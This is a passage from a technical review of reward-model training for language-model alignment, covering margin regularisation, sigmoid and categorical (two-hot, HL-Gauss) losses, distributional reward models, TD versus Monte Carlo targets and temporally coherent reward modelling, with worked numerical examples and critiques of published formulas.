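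Training on a single hard label keeps increasing the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, however large it already is, so margins have no limit. In *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined where this growth comes from. A reward model's score is the dot product of the last layer's weights $W$ and the *hidden state* $h$, the vector with which the language model represents the prompt and response. It equals $\lVert W\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The length of $W$ started near 1 and stayed there in all four models they checked, so wider margins had to come from the hidden states. The distance between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses grew during training and varied increasingly between pairs. When reward models keep improving on their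 training pairs but not on new ones, Hong and colleagues attribute this to the uneven lengths of the hidden states.

Their remedy, *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, adds a penalty to the pairwise loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\bigl(r_i^{+}+r_i^{-}\bigr)\right)^{2}.$$

Here $B$ is a batch of $|B|$ pairs, $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The large brackets contain the batch's average score. For a single pair with scores of 101.2 and 100.4, the average is 100.8. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the penalty is 10.2, far more than the pairwise loss of 0.37, so it pulls the scores back towards zero.

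As printed, however, the formula does not restrain margins. Its derivative is the same for every score in the batch, so it has no effect on the difference between two scores, and scores of 10 and −10 incur no penalty. The paper gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score, which is the gradient of a different penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2|B|}\sum r^2$. That penalty would be $100\lambda$ for the same pair, and it also fits the paper's explanation that the term pulls back outliers. For a single pair with a hard label, the margin that minimizes the total loss is 3.9 at $\lambda = 0.01$ and 5.8 at $\lambda = 0.001$ under this second penalty, but still infinite under the printed one. Anyone repeating the experiments should check which version the released code computes.

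In their first experiments, Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 UltraFeedback examples, with responses from 17 language models and preferences from an existing reward model called ArmoRM. They then tested on new prompts and on responses from four other models. Agreement with ArmoRM was lower when the responses came from new models. In one case, the ordinary model's rank correlation with ArmoRM was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The regularised models agreed best with ArmoRM in every setting. A loss that separately pushed preferred scores above zero and rejected scores below it did worse than the ordinary loss. Like regularisation, that loss anchors the scores around zero, but it widens the margins, so the size of the scores probably mattered more than their level.

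Hong and colleagues then trained eight-billion-parameter reward models on 80,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench. The two responses in each of RM-Bench's hard pairs differ only subtly in quality.

| $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
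| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones. The first row comes from Skywork's own released model, so its training may have differed in other ways, but the trend also holds across the other three rows. Hong and colleagues justify the tradeoff by citing RM-Bench, which found that accuracy on hard pairs correlates best with the quality of the resulting policy and that accuracy on easy pairs hardly correlates with it.

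A policy trained with the $\lambda = 0.001$ model won 9.02% of its length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, against 8.41% with the ordinary reward model. The "7% increase in win rate" in Hong and colleagues' abstract is therefore a relative increase, equal to 0.61 percentage points. The answers were also 39% shorter, a larger effect. None of these tests added wrong labels, so they are only indirect evidence about noise.

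Other attempts to restrain scores have had mixed results. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a penalty on the sum of each pair's scores in a reward model for mixed inputs such as text and images, but left it out of the final recipe. *SoliReward* (2025) added tied pairs when training a reward model for generated video. Accuracy barely changed, but the policy trained with that reward model did better. SoliReward's reinforcement learning divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a common scale but leaves outliers just as far out relative to the group's spread. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) proposes a penalty that gives every training pair a finite best margin. The paper presents this as a guarantee against overoptimisation, but the theorem covers only the fit to individual training pairs, and a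 policy can still exploit errors in scores of moderate size.

### A probability and its gradient

A sigmoid turns the network's raw output $u$, called the *logit*, into a probability $p = \sigma(u)$. This suits targets with natural bounds, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Because every response has its own target, a logit of 0 always corresponds to a probability of one half, and the scores can't drift freely.

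The gradients are the same as in the first section, with the logit in place of the margin: $p-y$ for cross-entropy and $2(p-y)\,p(1-p)$ for squared error. Suppose a correct program has a logit of 3 (a probability of 0.953) and a faulty test records a 0. The gradient is 0.95 for cross-entropy and about 0.09 for squared error, so the wrong label moves the logit only one eleventh as far under squared error.

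If the label is right and the polished program really does fail, the same small gradient from squared error delays the correction. For a label of 0, this gradient is largest at a predicted probability of two thirds and shrinks as the probability rises above that. With a step size of 0.1, cross-entropy brings the logit from 3 to 0 in about 40 updates, and squared error takes about 160. From a logit of 6, cross-entropy takes about 70 updates and squared error about 2,100.

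Squared error's resistance to wrong labels is more limited than the first example suggests. A correct label of 1 on the same program has a gradient of −0.047 under cross-entropy and −0.0043 under squared error. Under either loss, one wrong label cancels about 20 right ones, because the factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the gradients of right and wrong labels equally. Squared error gives all of this program's labels less weight than those of programs with predictions nearer one half. This can protect a network from wrong labels during a short training run, but with enough labels and a flexible network, both losses lead to the same probability.

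Language models that state a preference probability as text can also be trained with either squared error or cross-entropy (log-loss). *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines a reward from each loss and proves that, under both, stating the true preference probability maximizes the expected reward. The log-loss version clips probabilities away from 0 and 1, where a single contrary label would otherwise make the loss unbounded.

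### Building a categorical target by hand

A categorical output assigns a predicted probability $\hat p_i$ to each of a fixed set of locations $z_1,\dots,z_m$ along the scale. The score is the mean, $\sum_i \hat p_i z_i$. Training minimises the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i\log\hat p_i$ against target probabilities $p_i$, and the gradient for each location's logit is $\hat p_i - p_i$, which never exceeds 1 in absolute value. With squared error on an unbounded score, the gradient grows with the error, so a rating entered as 100 when the annotator meant 10 causes a very large update.

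The developer still has to turn each rating into target probabilities. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, describe several ways to do this for value functions. Take a target of $y = 0.62$ and bins at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Putting everything on the nearest bin would change the target to 0.6. The *two-hot* method divides the probability between the two neighbouring bins:

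$$p_i=\frac{z_{i+1}-y}{z_{i+1}-z_i}, \qquad p_{i+1}=\frac{y-z_i}{z_{i+1}-z_i}.$$

This gives a weight of 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 to the bin at 0.6 and 0.2 to the bin at 0.7, so the mean is exactly 0.62. Farebrother and colleagues appear to have swapped the two weights in their printed formula, which would give a mean of 0.68.

*HL-Gauss*, which Imani and White introduced in 2018, centres a normal curve with standard deviation $s$ on the target and gives each bin the area above it. For bins of width $w$,

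$$p_i=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i+w/2-y}{s}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{z_i-w/2-y}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.075$, the edges of the bin at 0.6 lie 0.93 standard deviations below the target and 0.40 above it, so the bin receives 0.655 − 0.175 = 0.48.

| Method | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest bin | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
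| Two-hot | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.62 |
| HL-Gauss | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Spreading the target over more bins makes the loss depend partly on their order. Suppose the model puts 0.9 on one wrong bin and 0.01 on each of the other ten. With the two-hot target, the loss is 4.61 whether the wrong bin is at 0.5 or at 0. With HL-Gauss, the loss is 3.87 if the wrong bin is at 0.5, which is closer to the target, and 4.61 if it is at 0.

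A categorical output can also preserve information that a single score trained with squared error loses. In the earlier example of careless annotators, 20% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 4 were random, and a response that deserved a 4 averaged 3.6. A network with one bin per rating would learn a probability of 0.84 for a 4 and 0.04 for each other rating. This distribution also has a mean of 3.6, but its most likely rating is 4. A developer who believes the lower ratings are errors can use the most likely rating as the score, but if those ratings come from people who dislike the response, the score ignores their opinion.

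Farebrother and colleagues found evidence that HL-Gauss outperforms squared error in value learning for games, robotics and similar tasks, where the targets also change during training.

### Range, bin width and spread

Unlike ratings, scores learned from pairs have no set range, so a developer who wants to use them as categorical targets must first fix their zero and scale. A range that is too narrow clips the highest and lowest targets, while one that is too wide leaves many bins unused. For example, if 11 bins cover −10 to 10, neighbouring bins are two units apart, and ratings between 0 and 1 use only two of them.

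For HL-Gauss, Farebrother and colleagues recommend tuning $s/w$, the ratio of the standard deviation to the bin width. Their default of 0.75, which the example also uses, spreads a target over about six bins. A much smaller ratio brings back the rounding error. For a target of 0.62, the mean of the target distribution falls to 0.611 at a ratio of 0.25 and to 0.600 at 0.1. A large ratio blurs the differences between nearby ratings and worsens the bias at the ends of the range.

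This bias arises because part of the curve falls outside the bins. For a target of 1.0 in the example, a quarter of the area lies beyond the last bin's edge at 1.05. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 gives a mean of 0.963, and assigning the missing quarter to the last bin gives 0.972. Either way, the best responses get scores that are too low and the worst get scores that are too high. Adding two bins at each end, so that the locations run from −0.2 to 1.2, puts the outer edges more than three standard deviations from any target and nearly removes the bias. Two-hot targets avoid this bias if the ratings lie within the range of the bin locations.

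Constructing the target also adds spread. Even if every annotator gives exactly 0.62, the two-hot target has a standard deviation of 0.04 and the HL-Gauss target has one of 0.08. A developer who uses the width of a prediction to measure annotator disagreement has to allow for this minimum spread.

### Absolute error and the cost of a wrong choice

A developer often uses a reward model to pick the best of several responses, so the errors that matter most are those that change the choice. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this kind of decision for rewards between 0 and 1. Let $r$ be the true reward and $f$ the predicted one, let $a^*$ be the best response and $\hat a$ the one with the highest prediction. Since $f(\hat a)\ge f(a^*)$,

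$$r(a^*)-r(\hat a)\;\le\;|r(a^*)-f(a^*)|+|f(\hat a)-r(\hat a)|.$$

If two responses have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.7 and the model predicts 0.75 and 0.80, it picks the second and loses 0.2 in true reward. The loss can't exceed the sum of the two prediction errors, which is 0.25 here.

Averaging over prompts turns the right-hand side into mean absolute errors. The root mean squared error also gives a valid bound, but a looser one, because squaring gives more weight to rare large errors. If a prediction is off by 0.5 on one prompt in 100 and exact on the rest, the mean absolute error is 0.005 and the root mean squared error is 0.05.

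Minimising absolute error directly would not help, because it is not a proper loss: its best prediction is the median, not the mean. Ayoub and colleagues recommend the log-loss because its best prediction is the mean and it also keeps the absolute error small. Adapting a theorem by Foster and Krishnamurthy, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average loss from choosing by predicted reward is at most

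$$16\sqrt{2\,(1-v^*)\,C}+136\,C, \qquad C=\frac{A}{n}\,\log\frac{|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training prompts, each with rewards for all $A$ responses. The finite set $\mathcal F$ contains the candidate predictors, including the correct one, and $v^*$ is the average reward of the best possible choices. The first term usually dominates, and quadrupling the data halves it. If the best responses earn almost the maximum reward, $v^*$ is close to 1 and the first term almost vanishes. Quadrupling the data then cuts the limit to about a quarter.

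One of their constructions shows that squared error can miss this faster rate. In a common situation, every label is 0.995. In a rare one, which has a 1% chance of occurring, the label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The learner must choose between the true predictor and a wrong one that is 0.033 too low in the common situation and predicts 0 in the rare one. Suppose the rare situation occurs once in 100 labels, with a label of 0. The true predictor's total squared error is then 0.5², or 0.25, from that one label, while the wrong predictor's is 99 × 0.033², or 0.11, from the other 99, so a learner using squared error selects the wrong one. With log-loss, the true predictor's total is 0.69 above the minimum possible and the wrong predictor's is 2.35 above it, so the learner selects the true one.

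Here a noisy label causes a large error under squared error but not under cross-entropy, although the wrong label on the correct program had more influence under cross-entropy. The results differ because the other evidence here is near the end of the scale. Labels between 0 and 1 can't vary much if their mean is 0.995, so 99 small deviations there count as strong evidence under cross-entropy. Under squared error, they count the same as deviations of that size anywhere else.

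Wrong labels weaken the case for the log-loss because $v^*$ is based on the recorded rewards. If 20% of right-or-wrong labels flip at random, even a perfect response has an average recorded reward of 0.8, so $1-v^*$ is at least 0.2 and the fast rate no longer applies. The theoretical case for the log-loss is therefore clearer for reliable software tests than for noisy human judgements.

Ayoub and colleagues compared the log-loss, a categorical loss and squared error by learning value functions for balancing a simulated pendulum, a task in which perfect performance is possible. With a simple set of input features, the log-loss and the categorical loss led to fewer failures than squared error. With a richer set, all three did about equally well, although the log-loss learned fastest. The categorical loss was sensitive to the number and spacing of its bins. The test used only linear models and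 one environment, so it is weak evidence about large reward models.

### Repairing the mean after binning

Ayoub and colleagues also examine plain binning, in which a categorical loss uses only the bin that contains each label. Labels of 0.56 and 0.64 both become 0.6, and more data cannot recover the difference. The error can be as large as half a bin width, which is enough to turn a real preference into a tie.

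Their repair puts the exact label back into the loss. With $\nu_i$ as the upper edge of bin $i$, $\theta_i$ as its parameter and $k(y)$ as the bin containing $y$, the *reparameterised* loss is

$$\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}e^{\nu_i\theta_i}+e^{\theta_K}\Bigr)-y\,\theta_{k(y)}.$$

Dividing each exponential by the sum inside the logarithm gives a probability $p_i$, and the 1 in that sum leaves some probability for a score of 0. When the derivatives are zero, $\nu_i p_i$ equals the average contribution of bin $i$'s labels to the overall mean. With $\nu_K = 1$, summing over the bins gives $\sum_i\nu_i p_i=\mathbb E[y]$, so the predicted mean is correct.

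However, the distribution itself may look odd. If every label is 0.62 and the bins are 0.1 wide, the labels fall in the bin with upper edge 0.7. The loss is lowest when the model assigns that bin a probability of 0.62/0.7 = 0.886 and assigns the remaining 0.114 to a score of 0. The mean is right, but the distribution looks as if 11% of annotators gave the lowest possible rating. Two-hot targets also preserve the mean, but they keep the probability close to the actual labels, so they are safer for a developer who wants to interpret the distribution.

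### Whether a wide prediction means disagreement

A *distributional reward model* predicts a range of possible scores for each response. The range could describe disagreement between annotators, which remains however many labels the developer collects, or the model's own uncertainty, which should shrink as the model sees more similar examples. Papers often claim that the range describes both.

A Bradley-Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the margin, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out. If half of all annotators love a joke and half hate it, its margin over a bland answer may be zero, the same as between two bland answers. A Gaussian reward model predicts a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and the preference probability becomes

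$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

Pairwise comparisons alone can't determine the size of this spread. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 give a 0.76 probability that the first response is preferred, and so do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that rating single responses against two thresholds removes the ambiguity. Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "excellent" is 2. If 84% of annotators call a response at least acceptable and 16% call it excellent, the thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean of a normal curve, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1. If the shares were 69% and 31%, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be 2.

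Fang and colleagues create the threshold labels by cutting scores from another reward model or a judge at two quantiles. They report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided preferences. But a label cut from one fixed score contains no disagreement, so the learned spread mixes the annotators' split votes with how hard the other model's score is to predict.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a categorical model, trained on pairs, that assigns each response a probability for each whole-number rating. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response's rating is higher. The paper claims that the spread of these probabilities captures both the model's confidence and disagreement between annotators. However, its gradient analysis shows that training constantly pushes the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the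 rejected one towards the bottom. With one hard label per pair, this removes the spread even when annotators would have disagreed.

Even when annotators disagree, their votes don't determine how the ratings for each response should be distributed. If seven of ten annotators prefer A, the model could rate B at exactly 5 and give A a 70% chance of a 9 and a 30% chance of a 1. It could also rate A at exactly 5 and give B a 70% chance of a 1 and a 30% chance of a 9. Both solutions fit the votes perfectly, but A is the controversial response in the first and B is in the second. Extra labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" on single responses can help tie the ratings to a scale. In the paper's tests on four benchmarks, adding these labels changed average accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

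*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing its model with repeated ratings of the same response. Wang, He and colleagues argue that Gaussian models can show only one peak, and that a *quantile* model, which predicts the scores below which fixed shares of the distribution lie, can produce estimates in the wrong order. Their model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided by the response's hidden state, until a set of scores remains. Repeating this 32 times produces 32 samples, which can form several peaks. On RewardBench 2, accuracy was 56.5% with one sample and 65.6% with the average of 32.

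| Model, 8 billion parameters | Output | Average of six benchmark scores | Average without RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | One number per attribute | 62.3 | 61.9 |
| QRM | Quantiles | 64.1 | 64.7 |
| URM | Mean and variance | 66.1 | 66.1 |
| Diffusion model | Samples | 66.2 | 63.9 |

The diffusion model leads the quantile model only because of one benchmark, RMB (last column). It still beats ArmoRM, which used the same training data and base network.

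For helpfulness, the samples matched the distribution of human ratings more closely than a single distribution for all responses did. For correctness, the single distribution was closer on two of the three measures. The model predicted several peaks for 37.6% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. The predicted shape therefore carries information about disagreement, but the model also predicted several peaks for more than a third of the responses on which annotators nearly agreed.

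The fixed base network may be one reason the model predicts two peaks. Suppose it gives almost the same hidden state to two summaries that differ only in a date, and annotators rate the accurate one 4 and the other 1. The model then learns to predict peaks at both 1 and 4 for each summary. These peaks reflect information missing from the hidden state, even though the annotators agree about each summary.

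Wang, He and colleagues use the same spread to measure the model's uncertainty. When the model abstained on the 30% of RMB helpfulness pairs whose two sets of samples overlapped most, accuracy on the rest rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. An ordinary margin can also identify close pairs, so this gain alone doesn't prove that the extra detail in the distribution is useful. Without abstention, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean score improved accuracy by at most 0.38 points.

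Disagreement is generally difficult to predict from the text alone. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) found only a moderate correlation between predicted and observed variance, and its models often underestimated opposition on the items that divided annotators most. To separate disagreement from model uncertainty, a developer can train several categorical models on different samples of the ratings. If all of them predict an even split between 1 and 4, the annotators probably disagree. If some confidently predict 1 and others 4, the models haven't learned enough about that kind of response.

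## Training on targets the model itself helps to produce

In value learning, a network computes part of its own training targets, and categorical outputs have done better than squared error. A reward model can also help produce its own targets when a developer wants a score after every step of a response but has only one label for the whole response. The model's later scores are one possible source of targets for the earlier steps.

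### One outcome for three steps

Suppose a language model solves a maths problem in three steps and gets the wrong answer. After each step, the reward model is trained to predict the probability that the final answer will be right. Its current predictions are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. *Monte Carlo targets* use the final outcome for every step, so all three targets are 0. *Temporal-difference (TD) targets* use the reward model's own prediction after the next step, except at the last step, which uses the outcome, so the targets are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.

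| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Monte Carlo target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TD target | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gradient of squared error, Monte Carlo | +1.0 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Gradient of squared error, TD | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.6 |

Monte Carlo targets lower all three scores. TD targets lower only the third score and raise the first two, because the scores rose from step to step. If the mistake is in step 3, Monte Carlo targets also penalise the two good steps before it.

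Such undeserved penalties average out over many solutions, but slowly. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 after step 1, and step 2 changes it to 0.6 or 0.4 with equal probability. The Monte Carlo target for step 1 is 0 or 1, with a variance of 0.25. The ideal TD target is 0.6 or 0.4, with a variance of 0.01, so it gives the same precision with a twenty-fifth of the data. The difference of 0.24 comes from chance after step 2. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* that the ideal TD target has the same mean as the Monte Carlo target and never a higher variance.

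The ideal target is the true probability after the next step, which is unknown. The developer uses the model's estimate instead, so any error in that estimate biases the target for the step before. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 after every step, but the model gives 0.9 after step 3, perhaps because it scores confident closing phrases too highly. Suppose also that each pass over the data moves every score halfway to its average target, computed from the scores before that pass.

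| | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Pass 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Pass 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Pass 3 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Pass 4 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The error moves back one step per pass. After four passes, the outcomes have nearly corrected the third score, but the first, which started out right, is 0.15 too high. More passes would remove the error from every score. With Monte Carlo targets, the first two scores would have stayed at 0.5.

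Neither target corrects for wrongly recorded outcomes. If the answer checker reverses 20% of its verdicts, solutions with a 90% chance of being correct are recorded as correct 74% of the time, and both methods train the model to predict 74%.

### Stop-gradients and target copies

Suppose the model scores a solution 0.6 after step 2 and 0.8 after step 3. The gradient of the squared difference is −0.4 for the first score and +0.4 for the second, so training raises the first and lowers the second. The later score moves towards the earlier one, even though it reflects more of the solution. A *stop-gradient* keeps the later score from being pulled down by treating the 0.8 as a constant. Nikulkov (2026) shows in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that if training minimises all the squared differences together without a stop-gradient, the best score at each step is halfway between the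 previous score and the expected next one, when it should equal the expected next one.

A stop-gradient blocks only the direct pull. The same weights produce both scores, so an update that raises the 0.6 may raise the 0.8 as well, and the target moves away as the score approaches it. The usual remedy is a second network, the *target copy*, which computes the targets from older weights. If $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta^-$ for the copy's, the update is

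$$\theta^- \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta^-.$$

Wu and colleagues apply it every 16 training steps with $\alpha = 0.1$, so an old set of weights loses half its influence on the copy in about 105 steps. A slower copy gives steadier targets but delays corrections. When they lengthened the interval beyond 16 steps on one group of robot tasks, the quality of the scores generally fell, and they attribute this to stale targets.

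### HL-Gauss against squared error in games

Farebrother and colleagues ran the main controlled experiments on moving targets. They trained value functions, mostly for Atari 2600 games, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy. In *Q-learning*, the network predicts the total future reward of each possible action. Its target for an action is the reward just received plus 0.99 times the highest value the target copy predicts for the next move. They trained the networks with squared error, with two-hot and HL-Gauss targets, and with C51, an older categorical method that learns the whole distribution of future rewards.

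When agents learned from their own play on 60 games, HL-Gauss scored clearly higher overall than squared error. It did better on about three quarters of the games, and on half of them by at least 10%. It also beat C51, which suggests that the cross-entropy loss matters more than learning the distribution of rewards. Two-hot targets did worse than squared error. The loss was not quite the only difference, because each method kept its existing settings, which gave the categorical agents a learning rate four times that of the squared-error agents.

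In a second test, the agents learned from recorded play on 17 games. HL-Gauss and C51 again beat squared error, whose performance declined during long training. Two-hot scored lower than squared error but declined less.

The gains extended to larger networks and other tasks.

| Task | Comparison | Result for HL-Gauss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Atari games, network with several expert modules | Squared error | About 30% higher score |
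| 40 Atari games with one network, recorded play | Best previous result | About 45% higher score |
| Wordle, transformer with 125 million parameters | Squared error | 40% better |
| Simulated robot arm, 60 million parameters | Squared error | 67% higher peak performance |
| Chess without search, 270 million parameters | Nearest-bin targets | Gap to the teacher engine 70% smaller |

On variants of the game Asteroids, larger networks performed significantly worse when trained with squared error and slightly better when trained with HL-Gauss. The last two rows of the table are weaker evidence about bootstrapping, because the chess network's targets were fixed evaluations from the engine Stockfish and the robot training combined Q-learning with Monte Carlo returns.

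### Noise, movement or the shape of the loss

To find the source of the gain, Farebrother and colleagues gave a network the same bins but trained its mean with squared error. It did no better than an ordinary network, so bounded outputs alone don't explain the gain.

To study the spread of the targets, they varied the number of bins from 21 to 201 and the ratio of standard deviation to bin width from 0.25 to 2, on 13 games. Many settings beat two-hot targets. The best standard deviation didn't seem to depend on the number of bins, so a developer who doubles the number of bins over the same range should probably double the ratio too.

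They also froze the trained networks' internal features and trained only a new linear output layer on them. Features learned with HL-Gauss produced the best play, so the loss had changed the network's representation of the game as well as its last layer.

The noise experiment added a random amount between 0 and $\eta$ to every recorded reward, with $\eta$ set to 0.1, 0.3 and 1. As $\eta$ grew, performance fell more slowly with HL-Gauss than with squared error. Because this noise is always positive, it made the targets larger as well as noisier. At $\eta = 1$ it adds 0.5 per move on average, which could add up to 50 over a long game.

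Farebrother and colleagues ran a cleaner test by removing a source of randomness from the games. In the standard setup, the game repeats the agent's previous action 25% of the time instead of carrying out the new one. Without these repeats, HL-Gauss and squared error performed about equally well.

One experiment isolated the effect of moving targets by using a task with no game and no bootstrapping. A network learned to assign a number to each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Each number was a sine value between −1 and 1 plus a constant, and the constant rose from 0 to 8, 16, 24 and finally 32. Each level lasted 5,000 training steps and used a new random pattern of sine values. Although the levels were equally hard, the squared-error network became slower at fitting each new set of targets. The categorical networks reached about the same error at every level,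 and HL-Gauss did better than two-hot.

The size of the gradients may explain this. When the constant jumps by 8, the gradient of squared error is about 16 for every image, while cross-entropy never gives a logit a gradient above 1. But the categorical networks also had bins covering −40 to 40 from the start, so they could represent all the later levels. Refreshed reward-model labels don't usually jump like this, since ratings stay on their scale and a changed preference only switches between 0 and 1.

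The most informative test compares Q-learning with SARSA on the same recorded games. The Q-learning target uses the action with the highest predicted value at the next move. That action can change whenever the predictions change, so the network is estimating the value of a changing policy. SARSA instead uses the action the recorded player actually took. The rewards, randomness and bootstrapping remain, but the policy is fixed, so each prediction has one correct value to converge to. Most of HL-Gauss's advantage over squared error disappeared under SARSA. If that advantage came only from handling noisy rewards or from bounded gradients, it should have remained.

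Switching to SARSA also removes the overestimation that Q-learning introduces by using the highest predicted value in its target. Suppose two actions are both worth 0.5, and each prediction is independently 0.1 too high or too low with equal probability. The higher prediction is 0.6 three times in four and 0.4 otherwise, so the target averages 0.55. Farebrother and colleagues claim only that moving targets account for some of the gain. The results without random repeats support that caution, because HL-Gauss had no advantage in those deterministic games even though Q-learning's targets still move. HL-Gauss may help most when targets are both noisy and moving, but one test used fresh play and the other recorded play, so the two results aren't strictly comparable.

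A reward model trained with TD targets on a fixed set of responses resembles SARSA, because the next step is always the one in the data. Based on the Atari evidence, a categorical loss should therefore help little in that case. It should help more when the developer keeps adding responses from a changing policy, although a reward model still doesn't pick the highest of several predictions.

Later theory gives reasons to prefer cross-entropy even when targets don't move. *XQC* (2025) proves that, under some assumptions about the network, cross-entropy has a bounded *condition number* in addition to its bounded gradients. The condition number is the ratio of the loss's steepest curvature to its shallowest, and when it is large, a step size that suits one direction is too large or too small for another. Ayoub and colleagues instead attribute cross-entropy's advantage to its closer link to absolute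 error. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses HL-Gauss for agents that learn only from their current policy's play, where targets are more stable, so HL-Gauss is also used where targets don't move quickly. These explanations don't account for the SARSA result unless the large errors that make bounded gradients useful arise mainly when targets move.

### A reward model that predicts its own final score

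An ordinary reward model can output a number after every token (a word or part of one), but the pairwise loss uses only the number after the last token. Nikulkov found the other numbers close to useless. At the halfway point of two responses, most ordinary models picked the better one barely more often than chance.

Nikulkov's remedy, *temporally coherent reward modelling* (TCRM), adds two terms to the pairwise logistic loss. If $r_k$ is the score after token $k$, $r_K$ is the final score and sg marks a stop-gradient, each response contributes

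$$0.1\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(r_{k-1}-\mathrm{sg}[r_k]\bigr)^2 + 0.01\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl(r_k-\mathrm{sg}[r_K]\bigr)^2.$$

The *smoothness* term on the left uses TD targets and the *lookahead* term on the right uses Monte Carlo targets. The final score is itself a prediction, unlike the outcome of a maths problem, because a pairwise label doesn't measure the quality of one response alone. If training on flipped labels makes the model give bad responses high final scores, both terms spread that mistake to every earlier token.

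Nikulkov trained the models on 90% of Skywork's 80,000 pairs and tested them on the rest. "Half" in the table means the score comes from the middle of each response.

| Base model | Ordinary, full | TCRM, full | Ordinary, half | TCRM, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 84.2% | 48.0% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 89.7% | 50.4% | 78.1% |
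| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on full responses barely changed, while accuracy on half responses rose for every model. The abstract reports an improvement from 50% to 88.9%, but the 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%.

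On Llama, with the weights above, accuracy on half responses was 61.1% with the smoothness term alone, 77.9% with the lookahead term alone and 84.7% with both. The weights have to be small, because raising the lookahead weight from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy on full responses from 92.7% to 88.3%, and raising it to 1 reduced accuracy to 72.8%.

The same tests support the stop-gradient less well than Nikulkov claims. The paper states that accuracy on full responses falls faster without it, but the published figures for the lookahead term show the opposite at six of the seven weights. At a weight of 1, accuracy was 83.8% without the stop-gradient and 72.8% with it. The labels on the two sets of figures don't appear to be swapped, because early and final scores are closer together in the set labelled as having no stop-gradient, as one would expect if both can move. The pairwise loss already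 keeps the final scores of the two responses apart, so a stop-gradient may matter less here than in ordinary value learning.

Nikulkov also compared losses for TC-λ, an earlier method that blends the scores of later tokens into one target. Squared error on the raw scores gave better accuracy than cross-entropy on their sigmoids, though the paper gives no figures for the cross-entropy version. This is a direct comparison of the two losses on a reward model with bootstrapped targets, but it does not test HL-Gauss.

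The scores after each token are only approximate expectations of the final score. Early scores were too cautious, as the final score tended to be more extreme in the same direction. They were also a weak substitute for labelled steps. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a maths solution, TCRM trained on maths outcomes scored 44.9. The best earlier method trained only on outcomes scored 43.2, and a seven-billion-parameter model trained on labelled steps scored 73.5. On RewardBench 2, TCRM scored about a point higher than the ordinary model with Llama and with the largest Qwen model, but about a point lower with 14 billion parameters.

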